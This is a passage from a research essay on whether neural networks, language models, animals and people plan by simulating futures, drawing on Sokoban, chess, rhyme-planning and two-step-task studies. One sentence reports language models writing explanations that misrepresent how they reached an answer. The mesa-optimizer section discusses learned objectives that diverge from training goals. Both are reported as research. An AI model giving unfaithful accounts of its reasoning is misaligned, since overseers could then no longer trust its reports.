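Guez and colleagues trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the grid, and each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares. Most later studies use a version with three layers that run three times before every move. The training was model-free, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels.

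After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. I2A, a program that runs simulations with a learned model, solved 84 percent in the same tests. When the DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5 percent.

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps by making trained DRC networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The networks kept computing while the board stayed the same, and they solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. Extra time can't help a policy that merely looks up an answer, so this result suggests that the DRC works out its answer in stages.

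A separate search program could still solve more of the hardest levels, but it took much longer. A larger DRC solved 80 percent of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 percent in ten hours.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and used linear probes to look for its plans. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, with one weight per number for each of the five answers, or 160 weights in total.

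A formula this small can't solve a level by itself. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the contents of the board, so the network must have worked out much of the answer. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network started on an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. These cases suggest that it evaluates its plans, but they were hand-picked. In a more systematic test across 1,000 levels, the predictions became more accurate during the five steps the network waited before moving.

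A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They designed levels where the network normally takes a short route instead of a long one. Then they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The change succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

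| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues thought these levels too easy and tested their own DRC on standard ones that a greedy player can't solve. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they changed the predicted direction of a box, the network pushed it in the new direction 49.3 percent of the time. In many of the failures, the new direction would apparently have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5 percent. After they stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

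The same experiments show why a probe alone is weak evidence. Another probe predicted the agent's own path fairly well, scoring 72.3 compared with 86.4 for the box probe. But changing the predicted path affected the agent's next action only 7.1 percent of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves about 60 percent faster during them than at comparable times. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network apparently learned to walk in circles because this gives it time to finish its plan before making a push it can't undo.

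### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism and could read the plan without probes. The memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go in a certain direction, such as right. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of a path. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

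Suppose a target is two squares below and two squares to the right of a box. The network builds a path roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible moves next to the box and next to the target.
2. It extends the marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. It prefers to continue straight and turns mainly when it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that runs into an obstacle and erase it.
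4. If going down first and going right first both work, the two paths suppress each other where they conflict. The path with the higher numbers wins.

When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, neither path could suppress the other, and both stayed active. They also made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. The network could then maintain longer paths and solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10, counting the outer walls. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

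The connections that extend a path contain a small world model, because they encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. A DRC is therefore model-free only in its training, as defenders of the model claim would expect. Whether the network searches is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan, failed to find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. The later work shows competing paths and a rule that chooses between them, which comes much closer to their definition of search.

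But the numbers in the channels don't measure how much reward a path will bring. Every step reduces the total reward, yet the numbers don't get smaller as a path gets longer. The network favours short paths because their two ends usually meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The network therefore compares alternatives partly by which path connects first, rather than by estimating what each one is worth.

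Sokoban suits this mechanism unusually well because the game's rules and the network's connections are the same on every square, which makes it easy to extend a path one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pacman and in a more ordinary type of network that plays Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

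### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. It is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Its training data came from tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, so unlike the Sokoban networks, it had a planner to learn from.

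Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold important information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. Then they copied the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first and measured how much the correct move's probability fell. In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square where White's next move would land had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest average effect for any other square was equivalent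 to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a path this information takes. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of White's next move to the square of the first move. Setting that connection to zero would reduce a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land, the effect was at least as large in 60 percent of the puzzles used for this test. They could also use a probe to read White's next move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy. In an untrained network, the accuracy for the square where that move lands was 15 percent.

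These results are hard to explain if the network reacts only to patterns in the current position. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they say the network may handle many other positions by rules of thumb. In 83 percent of their puzzles, Black captures the piece that has just moved or otherwise moves to the same square, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could show look-ahead but not search.

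Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. Probes could read the seventh move only slightly better than from a random network, so it seems to be near the limit. In 609 puzzles with more than one promising line, disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had represented both. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, likewise report that a Leela network reasons about several things in parallel.

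Cruz found that the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The head in the twelfth layer matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. When the reply lands on a different square, no single head has a strong effect. Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near. A general search procedure would apply the same steps to every position, so these differences suggest that the network has several specialised mechanisms, each of which looks ahead in certain kinds of position.

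### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network often finds a winning line but doesn't play it. If look-ahead decided its moves, it should play every winning line it finds. The researchers worked out which move the network would choose if the calculation stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would choose the correct move after a middle layer but chooses a different one after the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

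The look-ahead still works in these positions. A probe could read the next move of the winning line with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solves, and the same connection in the twelfth layer carried the information. But 87 percent of the discarded solutions sacrifice material, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers increasingly favour safe positions, which is normally good chess. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed, but to miss 129 it had previously solved.

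Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the discarded puzzles, this output estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A search one move deep would therefore have corrected almost all of these mistakes, and Leela's ordinary tree search corrects them when it has enough time. The network looks ahead, but its learned preferences for certain moves can outweigh the result.

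The order in which Leela's preferences develop across its layers also suggests that it uses rules of thumb. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, a later layer favoured checks, and only the end of the network found the winning sacrifice. Some studies found planning in Sokoban networks, while Nikankin and colleagues found that networks can do arithmetic with many separate heuristics instead of a general method. Sandmann and colleagues place their result between these findings. Leela uses both planning and heuristics in the same decision.

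### Must a goal-directed system search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. People have optimized bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues worried that its objective might differ from the one its designers used in training.

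Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They cite its planning process and its path channels, which resemble a learned value function but differ from the training reward because they ignore the cost of each step. The claim is reasonable if competing path segments count as plans and their strengths count as scores, but doubtful if a mesa-optimizer must have a separate, replaceable objective, because this network's preferences are partly encoded in how fast paths grow. The Leela network is a weaker candidate because it often does not choose moves that rank highly by its own estimate of the winning chances.

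In a 2022 essay, John Wentworth made the stronger prediction that training on sufficiently varied problems would produce general-purpose search, a procedure that can take almost any goal and return a plan. People use something like it when they plan meals and journeys with the same basic method. He thinks training should favour such a procedure over a separate solution for every goal, because it can serve many goals and what it learns about shortcuts in the environment remains useful when the goal changes.

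The Sokoban results lend some support to Wentworth's prediction, because model-free training did produce a planning procedure that works on new layouts, with more boxes and, after adjustment, on much larger grids. But the procedure always serves the same goal. Researchers have changed the network's route but not its goal, and nobody has shown that it could use its path channels to, for example, gather all the boxes in one corner. Leela's network also learned a single goal, and its look-ahead varies with the type of position. A proper test of the prediction would need a network that pursues many goals, like the agents in the theorem on world models, and evidence that it uses the same planning mechanism for all of them.

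In *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (2020), Matthew Barnett questioned the focus on search, arguing that a system can competently do the wrong thing in a new environment without searching for plans that serve a wrong objective. Suppose a cleaning robot follows fixed rules for picking up rubbish, avoiding people and emptying its load into the nearest blue container. The only blue containers in training were bins, but a new building has blue letter boxes, so the robot skilfully fills them with rubbish. Its behaviour looks goal-directed and the failure is serious, even though the robot never compares plans.

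Finding search inside some networks doesn't refute Barnett, because he claims only that such failures can happen without it. Leela's look-ahead finds the right move in these puzzles, but the network discards it because of a preference for safety that is sensible in most games. This supports part of his argument. However, these are errors in single moves, and the network does look ahead. To support Barnett's claim directly, researchers would have to find a network that steadily pursues the wrong outcome, examine it with the methods used on the Sokoban networks, and find no competing plans.

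## Do language models succeed by simulating futures?

Developers train large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and completed tasks. Most run without a separate simulator or tree search, yet they write software, use websites and do other tasks that take many steps. They are a hard case for the view that intelligence is simulating futures, because their training and design don't show whether they compare possible futures.

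Training on text could teach a model to simulate even though nobody designed it to. Zhu considers a record of an agent at work, written as a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. A network that learns to continue the record can learn both a policy, from predicting the actions, and a world model, from predicting what each action leads to. But Zhu warns that a network can continue such records plausibly and still be wrong about unfamiliar actions or long periods.

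Some researchers also argue that these models can't plan. A network does about the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the problem is, and Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such a system can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own. Maar, Paperno and colleagues reply in *What's the plan?* (2026) that a simpler kind of planning is still possible. By comparison, people are generally poor planners but do plan ahead when they speak.

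A language model could simulate futures in its internal activity, in the text it writes before answering, or with the help of a program around it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of internal planning, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word that came much earlier. A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

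Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does the second. As Jacopin recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it ended the next line with "rabbit". They used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

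The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also influenced the words leading up to it. In another test, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the word they injected 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

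This looks like a plan, but it falls short of simulating futures. The model had two candidate endings and wrote towards one of them. The experiment doesn't show that it predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results, which Bush and colleagues required of the Sokoban networks. Working backwards from a chosen ending also differs from running a world model forwards from an action.

### Planning ahead or looking back

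*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for internal planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

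Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right. When they switched off the largest model's features for "accountant", it did worse on such sentences. When they made the corresponding features five times as strong where models had failed, the models did much better. These results meet both conditions, although the plan reaches only one word ahead.

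The same models did little backward planning in couplets. They usually began the second line without much preparation and took the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. By changing the stored sound, Hanna and Ameisen made the largest models use a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features that prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

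Maar and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. They averaged a model's internal activity over lines with one rhyme and over lines with another, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activity at the end of a new first line. Without this change, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the change favoured "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so words before the rhyme changed too. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete the second line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the lines did lead up to their endings.

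However, a model could respond to a changed rhyme at the end of the first line without planning, by looking back for the rhyme only when it has to produce the rhyming word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore compared the models' activity at the last word of the first line with their activity at the line break after it. In the largest models of all three families they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although replacing the activity at the last word worked well, so these two models held the rhyme at the line break without using it. On ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than word frequencies alone, so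 models may hold information about later tokens only when the task requires it.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for another rhyme just before the rhyming word changed the rhyme. When he added it at the line break instead and let the model write the whole line, the injected word usually became the first word of the line, and the rhyme stayed the same. He also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

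Jacopin thinks this limits where the result holds but doesn't refute it. His models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he had to find features by a different method, one that favours those that produce a word immediately. The result from Gemma-3-27B makes it unlikely that planning at the line break is unique to Claude. The other models show that a program can write acceptable couplets by looking back at earlier text. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

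### Good predictions from a poor model of the world

A language model can simulate futures well only if it has learned how the world works. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts well must have learned this. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as sequences of positions. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

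Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a small number of true forces, but it predicted the rest badly. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

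Their general test adapts a network to many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. If the network relies on that state, it should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. Networks trained on the board game Othello did poorly at this, although nearly all their moves were legal. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. In one case, a network's reconstruction of the board had several squares wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

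We would expect this from Grimm and colleagues' work on value equivalence. A network trained only to continue a game has to predict which moves can come next, and two boards that allow the same moves are equivalent for that prediction until another move is played. Yet the networks had learned something more general. After training on Othello games, the transformer could learn to tell which player had more tiles with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for an untrained one. Ma and Rui also cite earlier work in which researchers read the board from an Othello network's activity and altered that activity to change the network's behaviour. A network can therefore contain a usable representation of the board and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task.

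Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the setup of the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues' network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring positions began with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It never did so accurately, and without distances it couldn't calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. It then predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to the whole path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done.

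To get the network to learn forces, Liu and colleagues also had to limit its input to the most recent positions. If a planet moves from 0 to 3 along a line in one step, it would reach 6 in the next without any force. If it reaches only 5.9, gravity accounts for the missing 0.1. A network given just two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to calculate this correction. Liu and colleagues report that it learned to represent Newton's forces. Transformers can therefore learn the law, but training them to predict accurately didn't lead them to it while an easier method was available. Limiting the input gave the network a strong hint, chosen by people who already knew the law.

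These networks had learned only orbits or games. Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to three general models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and 10 of its 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The test therefore shows only that the models didn't recognise when to apply Newton's law, which they could surely have recited.

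Newer language models can write a world model on request. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 such world models of games ran without error, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The errors were more often extra rules than missing ones. A planner might search one of these world models perfectly and still choose badly. These results are a reason not to equate fluent prediction with the competence at many long goals that the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires.

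### When reasoning in text is search

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, but each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If it can't solve a problem in one pass, it can write down a partial result and continue from there.

Whether a language model's written reasoning is search depends on what the model writes. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. This isn't search, because the model follows a procedure without considering alternatives. Now suppose it has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once. It might start with 8 × 3 = 24, notice that this leaves a 3 and an 8, find no way to cancel them, and go back. Later it tries 8 ÷ 3, subtracts the result from 3 to get 1/3, and divides 8 by that to get 24. This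 is search, because the model proposes steps, checks them, and returns to an earlier point when they fail.

Even the second case doesn't simulate a future, any more than solving an equation does. It would be different if a model booking a flight wrote that sorting by price would probably bring up tickets without luggage, that sorting by airline would not, and that it would therefore sort by airline. The text would contain predictions of the results of two actions and a choice between them. A model can switch between these kinds of reasoning within one answer.

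The text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote explanations justifying it. Such an explanation can mention several options and reject all but one, even though the answer was settled before the explanation began. To find out whether a written check affects the answer, researchers have to change or remove the check and see whether the answer changes.

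### Adding search and simulation from outside

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed how much a model could improve at reasoning without a search program. DeepSeek rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. During training, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the search method AlphaZero uses, but reported that it could not make it work at scale.

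In that attempt, they divided answers into smaller parts and searched for good continuations, guided by a value network. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so the developers limited how many the search could explore from each point, but it tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The search also depended on the value network, and they found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning. They thought search could still improve answers if a good value network was already available, but they couldn't use search to make the model steadily better, as happens in AlphaZero.

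This is evidence against one way of adding search to a language model. DeepSeek-R1 may still succeed by searching, because reinforcement learning could have taught it to search within the text it generates. Unlike tree search, that kind of search has no fixed rule for which options to explore or when to go back.

Other researchers have had more success with a simulator. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes RAP, which uses a language model inside Monte Carlo tree search. The model predicts the result of each possible reasoning step, and a reward function scores partial solutions. The survey reports substantial improvements in mathematics, logic and planning.

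SimuRA, which Mingkai Deng and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to web browsing. A language model proposes several actions and predicts in words what the page would look like after each. The agent then takes the action whose predicted result the model judges closest to the goal. On searches for flights that met several requirements, SimuRA succeeded 32.2 percent of the time, while a version that chose its actions without simulating their results succeeded about 14 percent of the time. An existing web agent never succeeded, but most of SimuRA's parts were new, so that comparison is weak evidence about simulation.

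Simulation more than doubled the success rate, which is good evidence for the usefulness claim. But the simulating version also uses the language model more often for each decision, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The simulator is also a language model, so SimuRA did better because it made the model spell out and compare predictions it could already make. Zhu describes another approach, in which developers train the agent to predict the results of its actions and then let it choose directly, without a separate simulator.

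### Acting in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can act in an unfamiliar environment. It consists of small games without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games.

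At least for games of this kind, these results greatly weaken the argument that predicting text prepares a model to talk about familiar situations but not to act in new ones. An agent can't have memorised the rules in advance, so to score well it must learn something during play about how each game works.

We can't tell from the score how the agent uses what it learns. It might predict the results of several moves and compare them, or it might recognise that a game resembles others from its training and do what usually works in them. Either method could finish the same levels with the same moves. On the day it scored 62.7 percent, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent on a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. Much of the result therefore depends on how the whole system handles its memory.

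Bets like those Richens and colleagues used could show whether the agent had learned a world model of a game. To find out whether it also compares futures, a researcher would have to look at its reasoning text or internal activity.

### Does the agent need a separate simulator?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out the best-known case for planning with a world model in 2022. His proposed agent plans by searching through the predicted results of its actions, as V-JEPA 2 later did. It predicts compressed descriptions rather than pictures or words, because many details of the world are unpredictable and irrelevant to the choice. In September 2026, the outlet Alliancy reported that LeCun still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

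LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system which produces one token after another cannot consider the consequences first. He adds that errors accumulate over a long answer. But errors also accumulate when his own planner predicts many steps ahead. A language model can go back and correct a mistake it detects, and an agent on a website receives the real page after every action.

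His position is also more moderate than the search claim. His agent can act from a stored policy in familiar situations, including a policy distilled from earlier planning. He considers planning indispensable only when no stored policy is good enough. The rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against him only if the models that achieved them plan neither internally nor in their text.

The opposing view is that prediction and reinforcement learning at a large enough scale will produce whatever an agent needs. Zhu gives a reason from robotics to take this view seriously. Fast-WAM, a network that learned to predict both video and a robot's actions, can choose actions without generating the video first, and it did about as well as systems that generated both. Predicting the future during training seems to have improved what the network learned, so that it no longer had to generate video of the future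 when it acted.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reinforcement learning could encourage planning. When a model learns from existing text, it is barely penalized for failing to prepare for "accountant", because the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway and the model continues from there. A model that learns from its own attempts must continue from the words it chose, even bad ones, so planning helps it more. If they are right, the largest and most heavily trained models may plan much more than the open models researchers have examined.

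The two sides therefore disagree more about where simulation has to come from than about simulation itself. Someone who expects scale to be enough can accept that a successful model simulates futures, as long as nobody had to build the simulator. LeCun's prediction would be wrong if such a model could also handle the physical world, where text is least useful. Zhu notes that researchers have begun to use GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots, which will test that prediction more directly than games do.

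Researchers could test whether such an agent relies on simulation by interfering with its predictions, as Lindsey and colleagues interfered with the rhyme. They would look for activity that represents the result of an action the agent hasn't yet taken, change the represented result from good to bad, and see whether the agent chooses something else. If it makes the same choice every time, it isn't using that prediction to decide.

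## Do animals and people decide by simulating?

Researchers can edit a network's predictions directly. Psychologists can't do that with a rat, but they can change one fact about its world and let it learn about the change separately from the choice that the change affects. When the rat next faces that choice, it should choose differently the first time if it works out what its action leads to, whereas a rat acting from habit will choose as before until it has tried the old action and been disappointed by the result.

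### Learning a maze without a reward

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which hungry rats ran a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer errors. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and almost immediately these rats made as few errors as the first group.

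Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats had learned something about the maze before they got any food as a reward, and Tolman later called this knowledge a cognitive map. A habit built only through reward can't explain such a sudden improvement. But the experiment doesn't show how the rats used the map, including whether they mentally ran through possible routes before choosing one.

### When the food loses its appeal

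Outcome devaluation is a stricter test. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then took the lever away, gave some of the rats the same food, and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the lever came back, these rats pressed it less than rats that still liked the food.

The lever delivered no food during this last stage, so the rats could not learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile by pressing it and tasting the food. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Dennett's rat, which avoids a food that once made it sick, needs only the second fact.

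Adams found in 1982 that more training could remove the effect. Rats that had pressed the lever for food 100 times cut back after the illness, while rats that had pressed it 500 times kept pressing. The same action can therefore start as a choice based on its result and become a habit. The rats with more training are evidence against the claim that an agent must search futures when it acts. The others support a weak version of the model claim, since something in them linked the lever to a particular food.

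### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) measured both tendencies at once in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. They had 17 people make 201 pairs of choices. The first choice was between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue one 30 percent of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, and each of these paid money with a probability that drifted slowly during the experiment, so participants had to keep learning.

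The informative trials are the ones with a surprise in the middle. Suppose someone picks A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. Treat each screen as having a single value, let both values start at 0.5, and let the win raise blue's to 0.55. Someone who knows the probabilities then values the symbols as follows:

A = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515

B = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.535

This person switches to B, because B is the better way to reach blue. A model-free learner credits the symbol it picked, so A rises to 0.55 while B stays at 0.5, and it picks A again. The two strategies differ only after rare transitions:

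| Last trial | Model-free: chance of repeating the symbol | Model-based: chance of repeating the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Rises | Rises |
| Rare screen, win | Rises | Falls |
| Usual screen, no win | Falls | Falls |
| Rare screen, no win | Falls | Rises |

People used both habit and foresight. As a group, they tended to repeat a symbol after a win, as expected from habit, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been rare, as expected from foresight. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixes model-free and model-based values. The median weight was 61 percent for the model-free values and 39 percent for the model-based ones. With those weights, the person in the example would value A at about 0.54 and B at about 0.51, and so would lean towards repeating A.

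Daw and colleagues also scanned their subjects' brains, looking at the ventral striatum, where activity follows the difference between expected and actual reward. The activity reflected both model-free and model-based values, and the model-based signal was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. Most researchers had thought this region's learning was purely model-free, so the result makes it doubtful that the brain contains a separate habit learner that doesn't use the task's structure.

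### Habits that look like plans, and plans that look like habits

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that habits can produce the same pattern of choices as planning if the learner treats the last trial as a cue. A learner could acquire one habit of choosing B after a reward at blue, and another of choosing A after a reward at pink. It would then switch after a rare win, as the model-based learner does, without predicting where either symbol leads. Such habits work best in the simplified versions of the task that researchers use with animals, where one side is the better source of reward for a long stretch and then the other is. Animals also get far more practice than people, so they have time to acquire the habits.

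Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that the opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look partly habitual. For example, a person who thinks a symbol on the first screen brings bad luck on the next will avoid that symbol after a loss, whichever screen it led to. When Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task better, with a story about magic carpets that the wind sometimes blows to the wrong mountain, people's choices became almost entirely model-based.

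According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original version also gives people no real incentive to plan, and researchers have since designed a version that rewards planning more. The 39 percent figure therefore describes how 17 people handled one set of instructions and payoffs, and doesn't show how much people plan in general.

Even a perfectly model-based result wouldn't show whether people had imagined possible futures. The two sums above are weighted averages, which someone could calculate without imagining a single trip through the screens. To find out whether brains simulate futures, researchers have had to observe brain activity.

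### Paths in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, contains place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can tell where a rat is by recording many of them. When a rat stands still, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this replay.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded up to 250 neurons at once in four rats. The rats moved around an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. In each round, they first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, then could get more from a "home" well that stayed the same all day. The unpredictable well was different in each of the first 19 rounds of a day, so each trip home in those rounds had a familiar goal but a new starting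 point.

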